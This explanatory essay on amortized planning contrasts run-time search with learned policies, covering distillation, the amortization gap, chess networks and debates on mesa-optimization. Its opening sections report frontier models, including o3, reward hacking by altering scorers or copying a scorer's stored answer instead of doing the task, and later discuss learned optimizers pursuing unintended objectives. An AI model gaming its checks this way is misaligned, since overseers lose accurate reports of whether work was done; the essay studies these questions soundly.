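# Amortized planning and the contrast between foresight and learned heuristics

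## What is being contrasted when people say "planning" and "shortcut"

Amortized planning means doing search or optimization during training so that a trained network can give a similar answer with little computation when it acts. This complicates a question people ask about almost any trained system that does something clever, which is whether it planned, by working out where its action would lead, or used a shortcut that had worked before. Engineers can at least partly turn planning into a shortcut by running a computationally intensive search millions of times, training a network on the results, and leaving the search out of the finished system. It is then not obvious whether the finished system "plans", and people who agree on every fact about it may still answer differently.

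An example from software testing shows how the disagreement arises. METR, a research organisation, measures what AI models can do on their own. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by changing the scoring code or by finding the answer used to check their work. One of the models was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. One task asked o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and the scorer compared the kernel's output with a known correct answer. Suppose a model given this task returns the scorer's stored answer and computes nothing. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the model satisfies the literal task, or its scorer, but defeats what the task's designers intended.

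Two people read a log in which a model copies a stored answer to earn points, and they explain it differently. One says the model foresaw the result, having worked out that the scorer would compare two outputs, that a copy would match, and that a match would earn the points. The other says the model repeated a trick without foresight, because training had included many tasks whose scorers leaked the answer and had rewarded copying it. Both explanations fit the log, and both may even be true of one model, if it first found the trick by thinking about the scorer and further training then made the trick a habit.

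A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps a situation to an action by whatever means. *Run-time search* generates candidate actions or plans and evaluates their consequences when the decision is made, as a chess engine does when it tries out lines of play before it moves. From here on, *planning* means choosing an action because of a representation of what it would lead to. Run-time search is one way to plan, but someone who takes an umbrella because she expects rain at five has also planned, even if she compared no alternatives. If she reaches for the umbrella automatically whenever the sky is grey, she has a *learned heuristic*, which is a trained response to features of a situation that usually works and does not itself compute consequences. Someone watching her leave would see the same behaviour in both cases. *Look-ahead* is a weaker notion than planning and means the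 internal use of information about future states or moves in deciding the present move. A network might do some of this without anything that a programmer would recognise as a search.

### Two ways to optimize

Let x stand for a situation, y for a possible answer (a chess move, say, or the torque on a robot's joint) and f(y; x) for how good that answer is in that situation. Direct optimization solves each case as it comes up:

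y*(x) = argmax over y of f(y; x)

Amortized optimization chooses the parameters φ of a policy once, so that its answers are good on average over the situations that the designer expects:

choose φ to maximize the average over x of f(π_φ(x); x)

After that, the system simply outputs π_φ(x). Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets out both problems in this form, but he minimizes a cost, while the formulas above maximize a value. He also points out that a gradient step that would have improved the answer to one problem instead updates parameters that all the problems share.

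A network can also be trained without consulting f directly, if a large number of cases have already been solved. Training it to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger process, such as a search algorithm, is called *distillation*. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had the engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in some 530 million positions, and trained a network to predict those estimates. Amos points out that this kind of training penalizes distance from the right answer without accounting for how much the error reduces the value. It also works poorly when a problem has several good solutions. A robot trained on demonstrations that pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half may learn to drive straight into it.

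Amos further distinguishes *fully amortized* models, which don't use the objective f after training, from *semi-amortized* ones, which keep using it, usually over several rounds of correction. Semi-amortized models matter for the everyday contrast because they combine planning with a learned shortcut. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for simulated tasks such as pushing an object to a target. The controller drafts a plan, uses a learned model to predict what the actions would bring about, compares the prediction with the goal, and corrects the draft in a way it learned during training. One plan takes 20 predicted steps, compared with 45,000 for a search method that repeatedly samples batches of candidate plans and narrows in on the better ones.

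### What amortization costs and saves

A policy that answers without solving the problem afresh will usually do somewhat worse. The *amortization gap* is the average value lost in this way:

gap = average over x of [ f(y*(x); x) − f(π_φ(x); x) ]

The gap cannot be negative, since y*(x) is by definition the best answer available. But it is an average, so policies with different patterns of loss can have the same gap. Suppose a policy finds the best answer, worth 10, in 95 situations out of 100 and gets nothing in the other five. Its gap is 0.5, the same as that of a policy that loses half a point in every situation. If those five situations come to make up half of what the first policy encounters, its gap rises to 5, even though the network hasn't changed.

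The concept comes from work on variational autoencoders, networks that learn to describe data by a few hidden variables. An encoder network guesses which hidden values produced each data point. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the encoder's error in two. The approximation gap arises because the family of permitted answers does not contain the true one, and the amortization gap arises because the encoder misses the best answer in that family. On images of handwritten digits, with the simpler of their two families, the gaps were about equal. On a harder set of colour photographs, reduced to fewer colours, the amortization gap was more than twice the approximation gap. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to policies, again measuring against the best policy of the same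 form. In a simulated hopping robot, they found that the gap did little harm to measured performance but mattered more during training, where it kept the policy from trying valuable actions.

In practice nobody has y*(x) for a hard problem, so the trained model is compared with an actual search, which has errors of its own. The model can therefore do better than the search. Bansal and colleagues report that their controller succeeded more often than the matched search method in all four environments. This may happen occasionally because, as Amos notes, a trained model can draw on what it learned from other problems, while a solver that starts from scratch can get stuck.

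Whether a learned policy saves computation over search depends on how many decisions the system will make. Suppose that training the policy takes 1,000,000 units of computation, and that each decision then takes 0.1 units with the policy or 10 units with search. After n decisions, the policy has used 1,000,000 + 0.1n units, including training, and search has used 10n. The totals are equal at n = 1,000,000 / 9.9, or about 101,000 decisions, after which the policy uses less. A system that will make only a thousand decisions should therefore search. Over ten million decisions, the policy averages 0.2 units per decision with training included, a fiftieth of what search uses.

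This calculation leaves out the amortization gap. If the lost value is worth 5 units per decision, the net saving drops from 9.9 to 4.9 and the break-even point moves to about 204,000 decisions. If it is worth 9.9 or more, the policy never breaks even. The calculation also assumes that the problem doesn't change. A designer who has to retrain from scratch every 50,000 decisions because the goal keeps changing would do better to search each time. So whether training is worthwhile also depends on *generality*, the range of goals, problems and environments over which a competence holds without retraining.

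Amos reports a case in which a trained encoder handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. The chess network first required much more computation, about 8,864 days of Stockfish's time on a single processor, to label its training positions. Even ignoring the computation the network itself uses, it would have to choose moves in roughly as many positions as Stockfish had labelled before it saved any computation overall. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a policy could play without search, and they set efficiency aside.

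### Where the term comes from

To amortize a cost is to spread it over time, as a firm spreads the price of a machine over the years it is in use. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) applied the word to probabilistic inference, which works back from observations to their likely causes. Their algorithms do computation in advance so that they can answer later questions quickly.

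Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, then argued that people do something similar. Most inference algorithms are memoryless, so they repeat the whole computation when given the same question again. To test whether people are memoryless too, Gershman and Goodman asked 146 participants to guess which officers in a military hierarchy had defected, given what others in it had done. One simple question formed part of a harder one. Among participants who answered the simple question first, their answer to it helped to predict their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28, not a strong effect), but there was no significant correlation among those who answered it afterwards. In a second experiment, participants who could reuse the simple answer were also faster. These participants reused one particular inference, whereas a trained network reuses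 a pattern across many solved cases and will produce an answer even for cases that nobody has solved.

According to Amos, reinforcement learning researchers had been amortizing without calling it that, since a learned policy is an amortized solution to a control problem. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) made the link explicit by classifying algorithms along two independent axes. The first is whether an algorithm produces a plan (a whole sequence of actions) or a policy (one action at a time), and the second is whether it optimizes afresh in each situation or uses a learned mapping. Most planning algorithms optimize plans afresh, while standard model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of its environment, learns policies. Millidge and colleagues knew of no work on learning to map a situation directly to a plan,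 and they suggested trying it. They compared such amortized plans to the fixed action patterns of animals, which are set sequences of behaviour that run as a unit. Under this scheme, the fact that a sequence of actions looks planned is not evidence that it was optimized on the spot.

In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) distilled a planner for simulated walking robots into a policy. They describe the choice between a learned policy and a model that predicts the effects of actions as a trade-off between generality and computation at deployment. The policy needs little computation but often does poorly in situations unlike those it was trained on, while the model may generalize better but needs more computation per decision. Ruoss and colleagues took up the phrase "amortized planning" for chess. Their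 usage shows that the terms are unsettled, because their network does no explicit search, yet they also say that planning is implemented by search and the computation of values.

### Three questions in one

"Did it plan?" combines at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Much of the confusion comes from treating them as one.

*Where did the optimization take place?* This question is about the system's history. For the chess network, the optimization took place in Stockfish's searches and in the training that fitted the network to them. For the model that copied the stored answer, it may have taken place over thousands of rewarded attempts in training, or during the task itself. This history only loosely constrains how the system works now. Training keeps whatever scores well, and the amortized formula allows for a network that scores well by running its own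 internal search.

One contrast concerns the computation that runs when a decision is made. The program around the chess network gets a predicted value for each legal move and picks the highest, without ever unrolling a line of play. Whether the network's layers do something comparable internally has to be measured. The controller of Bansal and colleagues gets its skill from training but still predicts the consequences of its plans every time it acts, so it is amortized and also computes consequences. Its results would not have revealed this, because, as Bansal and colleagues remark, success rates do not separate an amortized planner from a search planner. They look instead at how much computation each decision takes, which is a useful clue but shows little about what kind of computation it is.

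One contrast is in *counterfactual sensitivity*, meaning whether behaviour would change in the right way if the goal, or what actions lead to, were different. Marino and colleagues argue that a policy which maps states directly to actions cannot adapt to a new objective, because information about the objective reaches it only in training. This is right for a change in f, the standard of value itself, but does not cover a change in x. If the goal is part of the policy's input, the policy may well respond to goals that were absent from training, though how far it does so is an empirical question.

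Computing consequences does not guarantee sensible behaviour when conditions change. Bansal and colleagues describe what they call horizon-reset procrastination in controllers trained to be at their goal by the end of the planning horizon. In use, such a controller carries out only the start of each plan before making a new one with a new deadline. It keeps approaching the goal but, in many cases, keeps postponing its arrival.

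The two readers of the log were mostly arguing about the second question while citing evidence on the first. They could test the third by planting a wrong answer in the scorer's memory, with a visible sign that it is wrong, or by stating in the task that copied answers score zero. Copying out of habit would continue under these conditions, but copying that depended on the expected score should stop. However, a learned habit that responds to such warnings could also pass this test.

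Four views of the contrast give these questions different weight. Some people treat run-time search as a distinct kind of thinking that affects what a system can do and, some defenders add, how safe it is. Others hold that training can compile search into a policy, and that when the computation was done matters little if the answers are the same. A third group argues that if training rewards good outcomes, it may favour networks that think about outcomes, whether or not anyone designed them to. A fourth group considers only how behaviour would change with the goal and the consequences of acting, not the system's history or mechanism. They would not count the two readers as disagreeing until the readers named a changed version of the kernel task on which they expect different behaviour.

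## The view that searching at run time is a different kind of thinking

People who want to keep the contrast between planning and shortcuts usually start with what limits each kind of system. A program that searches when it acts is limited by time and computing power. A chess program that has the rules and a way to score positions builds a tree of possible moves for each decision, and with more time it builds a deeper one. The search doesn't depend on how the program has played before, so a deeper tree can turn up a move unlike any the program has made. The program also needs no example games, whereas a network that learns chess from examples may need millions.

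A trained policy is limited by the cases it learned from and by how far its network generalizes beyond them. More training brings its answers closer to those in the data. Suppose a language model learns from everything people have written about an unsolved problem. If it models that writing perfectly, it will produce more speculation of the same quality, because the data contain no solution. It might still produce a solution, but only through an error in its model of the data.

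Defenders of the contrast conclude that run-time search and trained policies carry different risks. A powerful search's behaviour in a new situation follows from its objective, so a small mistake in the objective can lead to extreme behaviour, and the designer has little else to adjust. The designer of a trained policy also chooses the training examples. The policy's behaviour should stay fairly close to those examples, and its abilities should grow gradually with data. If the examples contain little that is dangerous, further training could even make the policy safer, since it would follow them more faithfully. The main remaining danger would be misgeneralization, in which the policy extends what it learned to new cases in a harmful way.

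This argument works best for pure cases, and its defenders concede that practical systems are mostly hybrids. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained networks suggest moves to a search and estimate how good positions are, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. People also act on habit most of the time and deliberate when a problem is new and important enough. Defenders of the contrast tend to expect advanced AI to be a similar mixture that relies mostly on trained responses, because they take much less computation.

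Whether a trained policy stays close to familiar behaviour also depends on where its examples come from. A developer with more computing power can generate examples by running searches, or by letting the system try things and rewarding success. Unwanted solutions that a search would have found may then end up in the training data, and screening the data for them could be as hard as screening the search. So the safety advantage applies mainly to policies trained on examples that somebody has checked.

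### Whether training would produce a search

The contrast also becomes less useful if training produces networks that search internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer. A trained network that meets the definition is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose a network earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for routes to red things, and in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

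Hubinger and colleagues think varied environments favour such networks. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Let P be the optimization that training can supply, N the number of situations that each need a completely different policy, x the optimization that the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) what training must spend to build a network capable of that. Training then does best by choosing

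x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

The first term is what training can still contribute to each situation after providing the search, and it shrinks as N grows. The second doesn't shrink, because the network can direct all its search at the situation it is in. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best network does 5 bits of search and gets 102.5 bits in total per situation, hardly more than the 100 it would get without search. With 1,000 situations, training alone supplies 1 bit per situation, while putting everything into search gives about 32. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have no good policy in common, because a learned heuristic is useful exactly when one response works in many situations.

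Their other argument is about compression. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a procedure for finding the right action can be much simpler than a list of right actions. Listing every turn through one large maze takes a long list, but a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general program even though the network had been trained on only one maze.

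Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that training will produce networks that search. A penalty on running time would push training toward heuristics worked out in advance instead of search. Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves a network by small adjustments, but half of a search algorithm may be no use. They also note that evolution was under pressure to compress the brain because it had to specify it indirectly through DNA, whereas deep learning sets each of a network's parameters directly.

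Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that the compression argument uses the wrong measure of simplicity, program length, which ignores running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, may be the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow for all but very short lists. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, but gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiply-and-add operations in each and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If this network evaluated ten candidate actions in parallel, each evaluation could use only a tenth of the operations. A network that used all its operations to produce one good answer might well do better, and Vendrov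 doubts that gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough, if at all, to outweigh that advantage.

He allows exceptions. Randomized mazes have few regularities to exploit, so a network loses little by searching, and a preference for simplicity could then favor search. Future training methods might also have a bottleneck like DNA, for instance if many machines trained one network over slow connections. His objection is only to search. Gradient descent might still produce a network that represents a desired outcome and acts to bring it about without trying out alternatives, much as a thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one.

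The maze exception narrows the disagreement considerably. The argument from variety was about environments where most situations are new and need their own solutions. Random mazes are a clear example, so both sides can expect search there. They disagree about how many of the tasks people train networks on are like random mazes, and neither essay gives data on that.

### Two meanings of "search"

Vendrov uses "search" to mean evaluating candidates and returning the best, a notion he takes from Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). Demski contrasts an algorithm that can try many possibilities before it outputs one with a controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, which gets a single flight and has to steer well throughout. A guided missile could predict where its target is going and calculate a course from a formula, in which case it would be planning without comparing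 alternatives.

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), defines general-purpose search differently, as a process that takes any problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Her calendar is tight, so she looks for a free slot first. She leaves the choice of store until later because there are plenty of stores, and she picks a slot at the end of the day because frozen food has to go straight home. Each step rules out a large group of plans, and she never lists complete trips to compare.

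The two definitions classify familiar methods differently. A* is a standard route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves a set of linear equations with a fixed series of operations.

| Process | Evaluates many candidates? | Handles a broad range of problems? |
|---|---|---|
| A* | Yes, often millions | Yes, any start and destination on a map |
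| Gradient descent | Yes, when it runs for many steps | Yes, a very wide range of objectives |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No, it calculates the answer directly | Debatable: any solvable set of linear equations, but little else |
| A person planning a trip | Hardly, perhaps a few dozen | Yes |

Part of the dispute is therefore about what the word "search" means. Vendrov describes human problem-solving as not very search-like and Wentworth treats it as a model of search, but they largely agree on what people do. Even gradient descent is a clear case of search only when it runs for long enough. Vendrov would not call five steps of it much of a search, because the quality of the result would come mostly from whatever set the starting point.

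The rest of the dispute is about generality, and Wentworth adds two arguments that don't depend on listing candidates. The first is that there are general ways to produce heuristics. If a path-finder ignores the walls of a maze, the best route is a straight line, and the length of that line helps it choose which way to explore once the walls are back. Many kinds of problem can be approached this way, by dropping some constraints, solving the easier problem and using its solution as a guide. The resulting heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, so someone with a full calendar should look for a free slot first whether she is planning a shopping trip or a holiday. The second argument is that big problems contain smaller ones of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might include a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a procedure that accepts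 any pair of cities can be reused on its own subproblems.

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov agreed that general ways of producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks. He accepted the point about subproblems for recurrent networks, which pass their results back through the same components, but not for the transformers in common use. He still rejected the compression argument because, in his view, weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, favours small parameters, which need not amount to short programs. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that he had some mathematical hints that favouring small parameters and favouring short programs might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov said this would be a crux for him if it held up.

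The choice of definition also affects the safety argument. The claim that a search improves without limit as computing power grows only makes sense for a process that can use extra time to consider more possibilities. Gauss-Jordan elimination, for example, gains nothing from running longer once it has the answer. But the worry about red doors concerns a competence that can serve different goals, so it would apply to a network that planned like the grocery shopper even if the network compared very few plans.

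### What search added in a recent test

Demski points out that a search inside a controller can be only as good as its model of the world. A chess program has an exact model, because the rules determine what each move does. A robot usually has to learn its model from data, and the model may be wrong about actions unlike those in the data. A search that uses a learned model therefore also depends on generalization, which weakens the claim that only computing power limits it.

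In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested planners of this kind in simulated environments. Each planner runs the same kind of sampling search that Bansal and colleagues used as their comparison. It scores each sequence of actions by the distance between the outcome that a learned world model predicts and an image of the goal, and it evaluates 9,000 sequences over 30 rounds. When it fails, either it never sampled a good plan or it sampled one and ranked a bad plan higher. To tell which, the researchers had the planner score an action sequence known to solve the task. If the known solution had a smaller distance than every candidate, they labelled the failure a *search failure*, and otherwise a *scoring failure*.

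On PushT, where a disc has to push a T-shaped block into position, most failures were search failures (29 of 34 with one world model and 23 of 28 with another). On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, all 67 failures with the first model were scoring failures. The cost separated successes from failures well on these tasks when applied to what really happened (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but did little better than guessing when applied to the model's predictions (0.54).

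The researchers then compared search with a policy trained on the same demonstrations. The search began with an advantage, since a third of its first batch of candidates came from recorded demonstrations whose start and end resembled the task's.

| Method | PushT, solved of 96 | Metaworld, solved of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Search started from demonstrations, first world model | 80 | 100 |
| Search started from demonstrations, second world model | 79 | 102 |
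| Policy trained on the demonstrations | 41 | 128 |
| Average of the 30 most similar demonstrations, no world model | 44 | 127 |

Search scored roughly twice as high as the policy on PushT, but the policy did clearly better on Metaworld. Where the world model predicted outcomes incorrectly, averaging old demonstrations worked as well as the policy and better than search.

The PushT result is weaker evidence for search than it looks, because the two methods had different information. The policy received only the disc's current and goal states, not the block's position, while the search had images of both the scene and the goal. A policy given information about the block might have closed much of the gap. In this comparison, both methods produced all 30 steps at once, without new observations. Jia and colleagues trained the policy as a reference point, only once per environment, after obtaining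 all their other results.

Another of their PushT results suggests how much of the benefit came from the world model's scoring alone. The researchers had the first world model score 100 retrieved demonstrations, then carried out the one with the best score, with no further search. This solved 62 episodes, the same number as the full search from random samples, with about a hundredth as many evaluations. With the second world model, the full search did better, by 68 to 62. In the Metaworld tests, success required both the robot's hand and the object to end in the right place, and most of averaging's advantage over search came from the hand. On the object alone, the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

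The results of a larger search bear more directly on the claim about computing power. With four times as many candidates, the planner using the first world model solved 70 PushT episodes, up from 62. On a set of 112 Metaworld tasks, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 cases, yet successes fell from 45 to 43. With the second world model, successes on those tasks rose from 27 to 34, but that could easily be chance. More computing power did take the planner further from what it would otherwise have done, as expected from the safety argument, but without an accurate model the new plans were often better only in predicted cost.

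To rule out other differences between PushT and Metaworld as the explanation, the researchers also made the world model less precise while keeping PushT the same. At full precision, search with the first model solved 86 of 96 new episodes. As they stored the model's parameters with fewer and fewer bits, this fell to 57, 44, 6 and finally 0. Averaging demonstrations, which doesn't use the model, solved 53 throughout. Because only the model changed, this is the cleanest evidence in the study that the value of search depends on the quality of prediction.

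Two other studies of robot control found that choosing among candidates can be the weak point. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested 16 candidate plans at each of 64 moments from four tasks. Picking at random gave 50.2% success, and always picking a successful plan when there was one would have given 59.4%. A learned scorer reached 51.6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) reports a selection method that did worse than random selection on the one robot policy tested, where even perfect selection would have gained little. The paper limits its claim to that configuration.

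A planner may also need far fewer candidates than these searches use. The learned controller of Bansal and colleagues corrects its draft plan only three times. On their version of PushT, it succeeded 94% of the time when it replanned after every block of actions, compared with 34% for the sampling search. When both carried out five blocks before replanning, the search did slightly better, succeeding 90% of the time to the controller's 88%. The controller produces only four plans per decision, so it barely searches in Vendrov's sense. But it takes an image of a goal and plans how to reach it, so it may count as a search in Wentworth's sense if it can handle a wide enough range of goals.

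## The view that search can be compiled into a policy

Some researchers think training can take over even more of the work than it does in the controller of Bansal and colleagues, until a system no longer needs to search when it acts. An engineer who needs a logarithm can calculate it or look it up in a precomputed table and get the same number. On this view, a policy that gives the answers a search would have given is likewise as competent as the search.

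Defending this view requires showing that training can get a search's results into a network, and that a network of reasonable size can hold them. Most of the evidence that training can do this comes from board games. The question of size is older, and planning researchers were already arguing about it in the 1980s.

### How a search trains a policy

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network has two outputs: a policy, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. Before each move of a training game, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time and counts how often it has tried each move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give the rule that picks which move a to try next in a position s:

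next try = argmax over a of [ Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) ]

Q(s,a) is the average predicted result so far after move a, P(s,a) is the policy's probability for that move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves. The constant c sets how much weight the policy's probabilities get. Suppose c is 1, results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the search has made 100 tries. The policy's most probable move has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average result of 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 6/81, or about 0.57. Another move has a probability of 0.3, 15 tries and an average result of 0.55. It scores 0.55 + 3/16, or about 0.74, so the search tries it next.

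If that second move keeps doing well, it might end up with 70% of the tries, although the policy gave it only 30%. The program saves these proportions. Training then moves the policy's probabilities toward them and the predicted value toward the actual result of the game. The improved network guides the search in later games, which usually produces better targets. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes much the same loop for the board game Hex and calls it expert iteration. The search is the expert and the network is its apprentice, but the expert also improves as the apprentice does, because the search uses the network's suggestions.

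The network learns from positions, the share of tries the search gave each move, and the final results. It never receives the search tree, so it doesn't see the replies that the search considered or the line that refuted a tempting move. Training therefore teaches the network the search's conclusions but not necessarily its procedure. The network can reproduce those conclusions in any way that fits, perhaps by recognising patterns or by some look-ahead of its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of such look-ahead in a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's recipe. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela's network normally works with a tree search, and the engine plays the move with the most tries.

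Search rarely tries a move that the policy gives a probability close to zero, so training may never discover that the move is strong. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of each training search, so that such moves have some chance of being tried.

### How well a network plays without the search

Ruoss and colleagues used a simpler arrangement with a fixed expert, the chess engine Stockfish. Their dataset, ChessBench, draws on 10 million human games from Lichess and contains 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, which had 50 milliseconds for each. Their largest network has 270 million parameters and predicts which of 128 bands a move's winning chance falls into.

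The network could have solved few of the test puzzles by memorizing answers, because only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzles began from a position in the training data, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs and use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point rating lead predicts about ten game points won for every one lost.

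| Player | Tree search when it plays? | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | No | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 tries per move | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy only | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
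| Leela, value only | No | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela, 400 tries per move | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

Some of these results support the compiling view. The largest network solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero does with search, and Leela's value network alone comes within about 50 rating points of it. So one program's network can replace most of another program's search. But Ruoss and colleagues warn that such comparisons are rough because the programs differ in how they learned and what information they receive. Comparing the same program with and without search is safer, and those comparisons show that search still adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Stockfish is 412 points ahead of the network that learned from it, enough to score about nine points in every ten games. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect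 distillation is not yet possible, and they don't know whether larger networks would achieve it.

On Lichess, the largest network earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. Humans tend to resign lost positions that a program would play on, humans and programs rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Ruoss and colleagues call the 2895 rating grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", since online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

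It's also slightly misleading to say that this network plays without search, because picking the highest-rated of about 30 legal moves is, in Vendrov's sense, a search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict Stockfish's best move directly. These solved 65.7% of a smaller puzzle set, compared with 83.3% for networks of the same size that evaluated each move. Most of that difference seems to come from the amount of training data, though, because a position supplies one best move but a value for every legal move. Results from a comparison with equal amounts of data largely supported this explanation.

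One failure in their games shows what compiling can lose. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues labelled every such position as a 100% chance of winning. In a game against a human rated 2145, their smallest network could force mate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another. Both checks had the top label, and the network chose the slower one. The slower mate would still win if the network followed it through, but the network has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may keep switching between mating lines. It sometimes drew or even lost games in which it had an overwhelming advantage.

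Stockfish had computed the distance to each mate, but the labels did not record it. Better labels might have kept this information, but a compiled policy can in general learn only distinctions present in its training targets. A program that searches again at every move can recover the lost distinction by finding the shorter mate. Ruoss and colleagues in effect did this on Lichess. When the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, they used Stockfish to choose among them, so even the Lichess ratings reflect a small amount of search.

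### Imitating a search and playing alone

Leela's networks have improved since that comparison. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) introduced an architecture called Chessformer, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions about the same size as their own networks play better with less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and adjusts how they influence one another to suit the position. It learns from the share of tries that Leela's searches gave each move, and it picks a move in a single pass instead of running once per legal move. When Leela used Chessformer with search, it gained over 100 rating points, which helped it beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Improving the compiled policy has therefore strengthened the search too, and the best chess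 programs still use both.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. The search's proportions are only a rough guide to the move that a player without search should choose. Suppose a sacrifice wins, but only if five exact moves follow. A program that searches at every turn should play it, but a policy that often misses the fourth move would do better with a quieter move. The policy also trains on games played by a program that searches, but when it plays on its own, it is weaker and drifts into positions that rarely occur in those games.

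To correct both problems, the researchers further trained a released Chessformer network on games it played against itself without search. Their preferred method also penalized the network for abandoning moves the original network had rated as promising. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on forced mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength rose by only 12 to 17 points, depending on the version, and the researchers caution that picking the best of many versions may have inflated the larger figure. Either the mismatch matters less than the argument suggests, or such short training can't correct it.

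A comparison network trained on puzzle solutions instead of games had the highest puzzle score, 96.8%. But its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the network it had started from. The researchers attribute this to the change in positions. A plausible contributing cause is that every puzzle has a winning move, while most positions in a game don't. Whatever the cause, a high puzzle score, including the 95.4% that Ruoss and colleagues reported, is weak evidence that a network has learned to do what a search can do.

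The original network's accuracy also falls as the mates get longer:

| Forced mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer mates offer more chances to go wrong, but this explains only part of the decline. Solving 92.6% of mates in three requires an average accuracy of about 97% per move, while solving 58% of mates in five requires only about 90%. At 71% of the positions where the network chose the wrong move, the right move was its second choice. Further training corrected many of these errors. But the loop's blind spot remained, and training corrected none of the 390 positions where the network had given the right move a probability below 5%.

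### How large a compiled plan must be

The simplest compiled plan is a table with one entry for every case. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the situation and another 10 describe the goal, the table needs 2^30 entries, a little over a billion. Each additional fact doubles the number of entries, so ten more facts bring it to over a trillion.

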